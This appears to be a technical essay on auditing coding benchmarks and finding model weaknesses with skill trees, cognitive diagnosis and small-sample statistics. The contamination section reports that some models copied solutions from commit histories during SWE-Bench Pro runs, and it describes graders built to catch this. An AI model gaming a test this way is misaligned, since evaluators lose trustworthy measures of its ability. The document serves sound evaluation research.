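In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

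One fault was that some tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, which suggests that weak tests are easy to overlook. Another audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure for broken tasks, since a task with weak tests is broken but still solvable.

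Code can also pass good tests but be unacceptable for other reasons. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and would have rejected many of them. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

### What FrontierCode grades instead

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to be accepted. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change receives a weighted total of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones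 such as readability.

Several grading methods address the faults described above. A language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so that the solution isn't rejected over a name like get_annotation. The grader catches empty tests by running the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Other checks detect changes to files the agent had no reason to touch. Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass and a good one to fail.

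Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds, wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A thorough agent fixes both, but an agent that fixes only the reported bug would still pass a test written for that bug alone. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the eight models in Cognition's comparison, scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Kimi K3 dropped much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Version 2.0 also has larger tasks, so the drops don't measure thoroughness alone.

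Grading for acceptability depends partly on the maintainers' taste. In one task from the first version, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the solution fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably object to this, but someone who only wants working code might not call it a weakness. The overall score is also no more specific than the scores of other benchmarks. A solution with one such fault gets the same zero as a solution that does nothing, so the tester needs the results for each criterion.

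### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or their solutions. The model may then answer correctly from memory, which can hide a weakness. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to contamination because its problems and solutions are public on GitHub.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One problem, from Django, requires a parameter called edit_only that the description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

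OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and people checked the strongest cases. All three models had memorized at least some of the material:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly from a short piece of the problem description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
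- Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to produce details of the description and the fix.

OpenAI did not publish the share of problems that each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for memorization. Another sign of memorization is solving a known item but failing a slightly altered version.

Contamination also affects which models pass a faulty test. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass a problem if they had been trained on it, because the training data included details that the description leaves out. If two models are equally good at programming but only one was trained on the solution to the pylint problem, that model will pass and the other will probably fail. The failure then looks like a weakness of the second model, although the only difference is in the training data.

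A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the original issue and blocks internet access. FrontierCode 1.1 allows legitimate internet use but, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution. Cognition also keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, which reduces the risk of contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

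Ganhotra argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner set of items. For SWE-bench Verified, a tester could start by removing the 82 faulty problems, but this would mostly correct for tests that are too strict, because OpenAI found those problems among ones that o3 often failed. Most problems that models pass from memory, or because the tests are weak, would remain.

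## Breaking existing results down by skill

If a benchmark has enough sound items on the suspected skill, the tester can break the model's existing results down by skill.

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 363 of 454 entries (80%) reported scores for some subset of the items, such as easy and hard ones. But benchmark makers usually choose these subsets before anyone knows where a particular model fails. MATH, for example, sorts its problems into seven broad types, none of which isolates trigonometric geometry. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree, which derives subsets from the items themselves, and found that GPT-4o mini scored 49.1% on trigonometric geometry, compared with 75.1% on combinations and arrangements.

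### How EvalTree builds a tree of skills

EvalTree sorts a benchmark's items in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each item with its correct solution and writes a phrase that describes the skill the solution requires, without details of the item itself.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A clustering program, K-means, splits the items into groups with similar vectors. It tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the split with the best silhouette score, which is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the others. It then splits each group in the same way, and stops where no split gets a positive score.
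4. Starting from the smallest groups, GPT-4o mini summarizes the phrases in each group as one broader phrase.

The result is a tree whose root contains the whole benchmark. Each branch covers a narrower skill than the one above it, and each leaf is a single item. The tester then calculates the target model's accuracy at every node, or branching point.

None of the four steps uses the model's answers, so the same tree works for every model. *TIDE* (2026) instead builds its tree from models' behavior.

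### Picking out the weak branches

A low score at a small node may be bad luck. EvalTree therefore runs a binomial test at each node. The user sets a threshold τ, such as 60%. If the model's true accuracy were exactly τ, the chance that it would answer k or fewer of n items correctly would be

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, x) τˣ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed over x from 0 to k

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. If this chance is below 5%, the node passes the test as weak. With a threshold of 60%, the requirement is much stricter for small nodes:

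| Items at the node | Most correct answers that still count as weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 51 | 51% |

The program then works down from the root. It adds a node to the weakness profile if the node has at least five items and passes the test, and if every branch directly below it with at least 20 items also passes. Otherwise it checks those branches separately. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at algebra overall but good at the four basic operations. Listing "algebra" as a weakness would be misleading if the real problem is abstract algebra. Once the program lists a node, it skips everything below it, so no item counts toward two weaknesses.

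This rule can miss a mild weakness that is spread evenly over a topic. Suppose a node has 100 items and the model gets 50 right, which is significantly below 60%. The items are split into four branches of 25, and the model gets 12 or 13 right in each. With only 25 items, a score is significantly below 60% only if 10 or fewer answers are correct, so none of the branches qualifies. The program then lists nothing from this topic unless the model does worse on some smaller group further down. It therefore makes sense to look through the whole tree as well as the finished list, and Zeng and colleagues provide an interface for this. The list can also contain false alarms, since they do not correct for running many tests at once.

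### Comparing EvalTree with TextDiff and QualEval

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other ways to draw up a weakness profile:

- **TextDiff**, which they adapted from a tool for describing how two sets of texts differ, shows GPT-4o 50 items that the model failed and 50 that it solved. GPT-4o suggests 20 possible weaknesses. GPT-4o mini then searches the benchmark for items that test each one, and the suggestions with the lowest accuracy go into the profile.
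- **QualEval** has GPT-4o mini read the items in batches of up to 20, list the skills they require, and condense the lists to 20 skills. GPT-4o mini rates how relevant each skill is to each item, and an optimization program assigns every item to two skills. Those with the lowest accuracy form the profile.

The researchers first checked whether the weaknesses held up on new items. For two models, they drew up profiles from 4,000 MATH problems and used another 1,000 to measure accuracy on the listed skills. They ran a similar test on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The skills EvalTree identified consistently had lower scores than those the other methods identified.

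Not everything on its lists was a clear weakness, though. For Llama 3.1 8B, one list of ten included polynomial equations with complex roots, where the model scored 16.7% on the new problems. But it also included different numeral systems, where the model scored 46.5%, just below its 48.7% accuracy on all the new problems.

Low scores on the listed skills do not show whether a profile is complete, because nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real model. Zeng and colleagues therefore simulated models with known weaknesses. They wrote down ten for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots. If an item involves m of these weaknesses, the simulated model answers it correctly with probability

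P(correct) = p × dᵐ

With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the probability is 70% for an item that involves none of the weaknesses, 14% for one, and 2.8% for two. They then gave the made-up results to each method. Precision is the average share of a listed weakness's items that involve a planted weakness. Recall is the average share of a planted weakness's items that the profile covers, and F1 combines the two. For profiles of ten weaknesses, the results were:

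| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

TextDiff and QualEval had high recall because their descriptions were broad. For example, QualEval's entry for linear, polynomial and quadratic equations covers the problems on Vieta's formulas, but also many others that the simulated model had no special trouble with. EvalTree listed Vieta's formulas specifically. It missed more of the planted items, but its F1 was above the best score of either rival for most profile lengths on both MATH and WildChat.

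The simulation probably favors methods that sort items by skill. GPT-4o mini decided which items involved each planted weakness, so the simulated models fail on kinds of items that a language model can easily describe. A real model might fail whenever a problem contains long numbers, whatever the topic, and a tree of mathematical skills would spread those failures over many branches.

In the remaining assessment, the researchers trained models on new examples of the listed weaknesses, and EvalTree's lists led to the largest gains.

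EvalTree was also the cheapest of the three. When each method listed 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff's language model calls cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree's, and QualEval's about eight times as much. EvalTree makes one call per item and one per group, however many weaknesses it lists, while TextDiff goes through all the items again for every suggested weakness.

### Groups that are too broad

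Grouping requests by similar meaning can mislabel a weakness. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes good romantic stories but does badly when the story also has to be an adventure about a robot. The two requests have similar vectors, so they may be grouped together, and the bad result can make romantic stories in general look like a weakness.

Prompt2Box represents each request as a box in a space with many dimensions. The box for a specific request lies mostly inside the box for a more general one, and boxes for related requests can overlap. This makes it easier to group the romantic robot adventure with other robot adventures that the model wrote badly. Across 17 models, boxes produced 7.7% more low-scoring groups than vectors did, or 13.5% more when larger groups are given more weight. Bhuiya and colleagues did not have people check whether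 the extra groups reflected real weaknesses.

### An apparent weakness of GPT-4

A model's low scores on a branch may come from the scoring method rather than the model itself. Zeng and colleagues found such a case when they built a tree from requests on Chatbot Arena, where scores come from users' votes. They ranked 64 models at every node and looked for nodes where a strong model ranked unexpectedly low.

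GPT-4 did badly at a node about inclusive and ethical communication on sensitive subjects, where two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above it. The researchers read the requests and found that many asked for toxic content. An automatic moderation tool flagged 19.5% of these requests, compared with 4.7% of requests across the whole site.

When one response was toxic and the other was not, often because it was a refusal, voters preferred the toxic response 86.8% of the time at this node and 50.9% of the time overall. The node's figure matches 33 out of 38 votes, so the sample may be small, but a split that lopsided is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4's low rank therefore seems to reflect the voters' preferences more than the model's ability. A developer who trusted the node's description might have tried to improve GPT-4's ethical communication, although the quickest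 way to raise its rank was to make it refuse less often.

### Cognitive diagnosis

EvalTree places each item in only one branch at each level, but many items require several skills. If a model gets a question about dates and unit conversion wrong, either skill could be the problem. The model's other answers may settle it:

| | Requires dates | Requires unit conversion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
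| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | wrong |

The trouble here is probably with dates. Educational researchers developed cognitive diagnosis models to make this kind of inference about students. *Beyond Scores* (2026) explains that these models rely on a Q-matrix, a table of ones and zeros, like the two middle columns above, that specifies which skills each item requires. The statistical model uses the Q-matrix and the answers to estimate which skills each test-taker has mastered.

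One of the simplest cognitive diagnosis models is DINA, in which a test-taker either has a skill or doesn't, and an item requires all its skills at once:

P(correct) = 1 − sⱼ if the test-taker has every skill that item j requires

P(correct) = gⱼ otherwise

The slip rate sⱼ allows for mistakes by test-takers who have the skills, and the guessing rate gⱼ allows for lucky answers by those who don't.

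In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied DINA to 2,765 language models and 903 of the hardest MATH problems. They grouped the problems by their text to get 28 skills and a first Q-matrix, then revised the matrix using the models' results. For example, the revision moved a problem about two quadratic equations with a common root from complex numbers to equation solving and the range of functions, which fit the solution better.

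On the profiles' scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek's models averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 on vector operations. The estimated slip rates imply that even a model with all the required skills would get a typical problem right only about half the time, so the 28 yes-or-no skills evidently leave out much of what makes these problems hard. Liu and colleagues also removed problems that fewer than 5% of the models solved, because such problems do little to distinguish between models. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes evidence of weaknesses that nearly all models share.

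Experts can also write the Q-matrix. For *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators with finance training wrote 210 questions, three for each of 70 concepts from China's accounting exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ByteDance's Doubao both scored 0.84 overall, but Gemini was better at topics such as leases, and Doubao at long-term investment and financing decisions.

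Three questions per concept are very few, and some of the estimates look odd. GLM4 was estimated to have mastered 40 concepts with an accuracy of 0.63, while Doubao was estimated to have mastered only 34 with an accuracy of 0.84. Anyone using such a profile should check it against the model's answers, as Kuang and colleagues did for Claude 3.5. Their analysis found that Claude 3.5 had not mastered two concepts, and it had answered all six questions about them incorrectly.

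### SkillEval: profiles of 100 skills

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, applied cognitive diagnosis to 3,811 models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. GPT-4o mini named the skills that each item requires, which produced 13,276 different phrases. A clustering program merged these into 100 skills. The probability that model i answers item j correctly is then

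P(correct) = σ( f( αⱼ(θᵢ − dⱼ) ⊙ qⱼ ) )

The parts of the equation are:

- θᵢ is the model's profile, a list of 100 mastery values between 0 and 1.
- dⱼ is the item's difficulty on each skill, so θᵢ − dⱼ is positive where the model's mastery exceeds the difficulty.
- αⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.
- qⱼ is the item's row in the Q-matrix. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry, which sets every skill that the item doesn't require to zero.
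- f is a small neural network that combines the remaining values into one number, and σ turns that number into a probability.

The network f has no negative weights, so higher mastery of a skill can never lower the predicted probability. The system estimates αⱼ and dⱼ from the item's text, so it can make predictions for new items. Training adjusts the profiles and the other values until the predictions fit the recorded answers as well as possible.

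SkillEval can give partial credit for having some of the skills an item requires, whereas DINA treats models with only some of them as if they had none. One item about people trading books requires two tracking skills. Models with both skills got it right 74% of the time, models with only one got it right 33% or 22% of the time, depending on the skill, and models with neither got it right 10% of the time. On an IFEval item involving word counts and a dialogue in Urdu, models with only the word-count skill had 97% accuracy, and those with only the Urdu skill had 42%.

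Three annotators with engineering degrees checked the labels by judging whether each item needed the named skill. By majority vote, they accepted 83.6% of the 780 item-skill pairs they judged. They did not check whether GPT-4o mini had overlooked other skills.

Arda and colleagues also trained the system several times from different random starting points. For a typical skill, the models' mastery values from two runs correlated at 0.96. For IRTNet, an earlier system that gives each model between 232 and 1,024 unnamed ability values, the correlation was about 0, because nothing ties a given value to the same ability in each run. Even after they rotated one run's values to match another's as closely as possible, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43. A developer can't do much with a low value when the ability it measures has no name and changes with the next training run.

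The 0.96 figure applies to a fixed Q-matrix. When GPT-4o mini labeled 2,470 items twice from the same questions, the overlap between the two sets of labels was 0.73, where 1 means identical wording. The researchers did not test how much a new set of labels would change the profiles.

Named skills also make predictions about individual items slightly worse. On items that neither system had seen in training, SkillEval correctly predicted 67.6% of the models' results, compared with 69.4% for the largest version of IRTNet. SkillEval can only use the skills assigned to an item, while IRTNet can use all its values for every item. SkillEval was better at predicting scores on whole benchmarks. Its predicted scores on IFEval correlated at 0.966 with the real ones, compared with 0.718 for IRTNet.

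The labels and profiles help little with skills that have no results. Arda and colleagues left IFEval and MuSR out of the training, then used SkillEval to choose a model for each IFEval item. The chosen model was right 41.0% of the time, compared with 43.7% for a random choice.

### Do skill profiles only restate overall ability?

Benchmarks rank models in much the same order, so a skill profile might just be 100 slightly different versions of the overall score. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between models' average mastery and their plain accuracy. But two models with the same average can have different profiles, so testing this objection requires looking at individual skills.

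For each of the 41 skills with at least ten unseen items, Arda and colleagues calculated whether models with higher estimated mastery did better on those items than other models with the same overall accuracy. They then repeated this with stricter comparisons. As a control, they shuffled the unseen items at random between skills from the same benchmark, which should remove any real connection between the items and the named skill.

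| Models compared have the same | Correlation with mastery | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The correlation of 0.35 is clearly above zero, so the profiles reflect more than overall ability. But the shuffled skills still give a correlation of 0.22, so much of the 0.35 comes from differences between whole benchmarks. Some information about single skills remains after accounting for the benchmarks, but almost none remains after accounting for the benchmarks' own subtasks. GPT-4o mini was given the subtask's name when it labeled each item, which may explain some of the overlap between skills and subtasks. Results on as few as ten items are also noisy, which keeps all the correlations low.

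Another SkillEval experiment supports the same conclusion. It predicted which items each of 200 new models would get right. The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that an item the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.682 when every model was given the same average profile and 0.693 when each had its own profile, estimated from 7,618 answers. So most of what SkillEval can predict about success on single items comes from the items' difficulty, and very little from the model's strengths and weaknesses. The individual profiles were more useful for predicting benchmark scores, where they cut the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

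These are averages over many models and skills, so a particular model could still have one severe weakness. But they suggest starting with the simplest breakdown, accuracy by subtask, which anyone with the item results can calculate without a Q-matrix or results from thousands of other models. EvalTree is a sensible next step if the subtasks are too broad. Cognitive diagnosis makes most sense when items combine several skills and results from many models are available. It also needs many answers from a new model to profile it. With 100 items that SkillEval chose adaptively, the estimated profiles correlated at only 0.53 with profiles estimated from all the answers.

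A low score for a skill can also come from a habit unrelated to the skill. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard and estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better or worse on items with particular correct answers. A model that tends to answer "yes", for example, will look weak on any skill whose items mostly have the answer "no". The tester can check for this by splitting the subgroup's results by correct answer.

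## Judging whether a low score on a few items is real

The more precisely a tester describes a weakness, the fewer items there usually are to support it. A benchmark may have 500 instruction-following prompts, but only 20 that limit the number of sentences. Suppose a model passes 15 of those 20, and 90% of the prompts overall. Three more passes would have closed the gap of 15 percentage points, so it may not reflect a real weakness.

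### A 95% interval for 15 out of 20

A confidence interval is a range of true pass rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the tester repeated the test many times with new prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true rate. For a pass rate p on n items, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, this gives 0.710 ± 0.178, or about 53% to 89%. The model may fail almost half of such prompts, or it may do nearly as well on them as on everything else.

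More items narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Items | Passed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% |
| 40 | 30 | 60% to 86% |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% |
| 288 | 216 | 70% to 80% |

A margin of plus or minus 5 points on just one of IFEval's 25 types of instruction therefore takes nearly 290 items, which is more than half of the benchmark's 541 prompts.

A real difference can also go undetected when subgroups are small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a content moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items in an unidentified language and 4 of 46 safe items in English. The confidence interval for the first group's error rate runs from 5% to 45%. The true gap between the groups would have to be roughly 36 to 41 percentage points for a standard significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant result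 is therefore very weak evidence that the system treats the two groups alike.

These intervals are for accuracy on similar prompts in general, not just the 20 in the benchmark. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the existing items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". If a model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy here is exactly 15 out of 20. But the claim that it is weak at sentence limits is about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider interval.

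### Why the usual error bars are too small

Many researchers calculate a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. For 15 passes out of 20 it gives 56% to 94%, which is close to the Wilson interval. But if a model fails all five prompts of some type, the formula gives 0% to 0%, which leaves no room for uncertainty after only five prompts. The Wilson interval is 0% to 43%.

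*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true accuracies and 3, 10, 30 or 100 items per set. Even with 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well at every size, as did a Bayesian method that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures) distribution.

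Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when there are plenty of independent items, though they deliberately give no exact number at which it becomes safe. They still favour the alternatives, which they argue are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large benchmarks. This seems right, although the choice makes little difference for 100 items and a middling score. With 75 passes, the normal interval is 67% to 83% and the Wilson interval is 66% to 82%.

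Another popular method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and measures how much the score varies. It also did badly in their simulations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident below 100 items, and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15. With so few items, reading the failures is probably more useful than calculating a rate.

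### When items share a source

All these formulas assume the items are independent. If several prompts are variants of one template, a model that fails one will often fail the others, so each extra variant adds little information.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's score varies between samples of GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to produce many variants of each school mathematics problem. When a small model answered one problem from each of 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

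Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per source, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source, which was about 0.74 in Qiu's experiment. If the 20 prompts about sentence limits were five variants each of four templates, with the same ρ, the design effect would be almost 4, so the 20 prompts would give only about as much information as five independent ones.

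The correlation is much weaker between SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project, typically about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would. A tester who can estimate the correlation, ρ, from earlier results can multiply the width of the interval by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, this brought the intervals for ordinary accuracy close to 95% coverage.

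### Looking at 25 subgroups at once

A tester who looks through enough subgroups will find a low score somewhere. If the model's true pass rate for sentence limits is 90%, the chance that it passes 15 or fewer of the 20 prompts is 4.3%. This chance is called the p-value, and by the usual 5% standard the result is significant. But suppose the tester checks 25 independent subgroups at the 5% level and the model has no weakness in any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

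1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72

or 72%. There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.2%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5%/25, the next with 5%/24, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer weaknesses.
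- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses. It finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than 5% × (its rank)/25, and reports that subgroup and all those before it.

Suppose the model passes between 11 and 15 prompts in five of the 25 subgroups, and at least 16 in all the others:

| Passed (of 20) | p-value | No correction | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
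|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.006% | weak | weak | weak |
| 12 | 0.04% | weak | weak | weak |
| 13 | 0.24% | weak | – | weak |
| 14 | 1.1% | weak | – | – |
| 15 | 4.3% | weak | – | – |

Bonferroni gives the same result as Holm here.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it easier to miss real weaknesses. If the model's true pass rate on some type of prompt is 65%, a tester with 20 prompts and no correction will miss the weakness 12% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, the model counts as weak only if it passes 12 or fewer, and the tester will miss the weakness 60% of the time.

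The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can determine whether any result remains significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Six of these were between Recovery, one of its own scores, and existing benchmarks. Three of the six were significant both without a correction and after Benjamini–Hochberg, but none were significant after Holm.

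Benjamini–Hochberg seems better for listing possible weaknesses, because a false alarm only leads to an extra follow-up test. Holm is safer for a public claim about one particular weakness. Either way, the correction has to include every subgroup the tester looked at. The statistics library *evalci* (2026) therefore applies it to all the comparisons, not just those somebody might want to report.

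Testing fewer subgroups also helps. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of image editing, divides its tasks into 19 subtypes, several with 21 items or fewer. It treats differences between the subtypes as exploratory and bases its main claims on five broader categories with at least 56 items each. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the correction to its main tests and treats separate analyses of single benchmarks as exploratory.

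Zeng and colleagues leave any adjustment for false alarms to the choice of the threshold τ, rather than correcting EvalTree's tests. This can work well if τ is far below the model's usual accuracy. If τ is 60% and the model's true accuracy is 75% on every skill, a group of 20 items will produce a false alarm only about 0.02% of the time. But with the same τ and group size, the test would flag a skill with a true accuracy of 50% as weak only 13% of the time. The tester also can't work out the overall risk of a false alarm from τ alone, because it depends on the true accuracies, which nobody knows.

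### Borrowing information from other subgroups

If a model does well on 24 types of instruction, a poor result on 20 prompts of another type is more likely to be partly bad luck. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this idea to estimate accuracy on small subgroups. Their empirical Bayes estimate combines a subgroup's own score, Z, with a prediction, f, from a regression on the results of many subgroups:

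estimate = A/(A + σ²) × Z + σ²/(A + σ²) × f

σ² is the variance of the subgroup's score due to chance, which is large when there are few items. A measures how far the true scores tend to be from the predictions. To calculate it, they average (Z − f)² − σ² over all the subgroups, and use zero if the result is negative.

For 15 passes out of 20, σ² is 0.75 × 0.25/20, or about 0.0094. If the regression predicts 90% and true scores typically differ from the predictions by five points, A is 0.05², or 0.0025. The subgroup's own score then gets a weight of 0.21, and the estimate is 87%. With 150 passes out of 200, the weight would be 0.73 and the estimate 79%.

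Fogliato and colleagues tested the method with four small open models on 12 multiple-choice datasets. They drew small samples 1,000 times and compared the method's estimates with accuracy on the full datasets. Its mean squared error averaged 30% lower than that of the subgroups' own scores and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. When every subgroup had the same number of items, the typical improvement over the subgroups' own scores was 19% with 10 items per subgroup, 16% with 20, and 14% with 50. The confidence intervals were also about 20% narrower.

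The method can hide a model's weakness on a particular task. The regression could use the topic of the questions, but in practice its predictions for a given model hardly differed between tasks, so the method mostly pulled the estimates toward the model's general level.

The estimate is most misleading when one subgroup is very different from the rest. Suppose the model passes only 4 of 20 prompts of one type, while the prediction is again 90% and the other subgroups' true scores typically differ from it by five points. With 25 subgroups, the estimate for this one is about 39%. With 200, the exception has much less influence on A, the estimated variance of true scores around their predictions, and the estimate rises to 63%, well above the subgroup's Wilson interval of 8% to 42%.

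Fogliato and colleagues warn against using the method when only some of the subgroups matter, because it minimizes the average error over all of them. Its 95% intervals also have the right coverage only on average across subgroups, so the interval for an unusual subgroup may miss the true value much more often. A tester can still use the estimates to rank many small subgroups, but should keep the original scores beside them and investigate any large difference between the two.

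### Exploring on one half and confirming on the other

Corrections for multiple comparisons require a list of the tests, but testers often define a subgroup only after reading the failures. For example, a tester may notice that several failed prompts combine a sentence limit with a request for dialogue. There is no good way to count the other patterns they might have noticed instead. Testing the pattern on items that weren't used to find it avoids this problem.

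Zeng and colleagues checked EvalTree in this way. They found weak branches using one set of items, then placed new items on the tree according to the skills each item required. Accuracy on the new items in weak branches was generally below the threshold τ, and generally fell further when they lowered τ. This supports the method as a whole, but each listed weakness still needs its own check.

Splitting a small subgroup has a price. With 10 prompts left for confirmation, the model has to pass six or fewer to be significantly below 90%. If its true pass rate is 65%, this happens only 49% of the time. With 40 prompts, it has to pass 32 or fewer, which happens about 99% of the time. A tester could proceed as follows:

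1. Divide the items at random before looking at any results, and keep items from the same source together. When Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic separately by difficulty level, most of the original questions in one part also appeared in the other, in an easier or harder version.
2. Explore the first half freely. Break the results down by skill, read the failures, and use Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which subgroups deserve attention.
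3. Write down a few suspected weaknesses. For each one, state which items belong to it, without reference to the model's answers, and which pass rate to compare it with.
4. Count the matching items in the second half. If there are too few to detect a difference that matters, write new ones before looking at the results.
5. Test only the suspected weaknesses on these items, using Holm if there are several. Report the pass rate from this test with its Wilson interval. The rate from the first half will usually be too low, because the tester chose the subgroup for its low score.
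6. If the results suggest a new pattern, treat it as another suspicion and collect fresh items to test it.

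## Varying known items to expose unreliable behaviour

The easiest way to get new items is to make small changes to old ones. If a model keeps to a limit of 600 words, the tester can change the limit to 610 and check whether the model still keeps to it. Ten variants of one prompt are weaker evidence about a whole kind of task than ten unrelated prompts, but they can show how reliably the model succeeds on a known item when details change.

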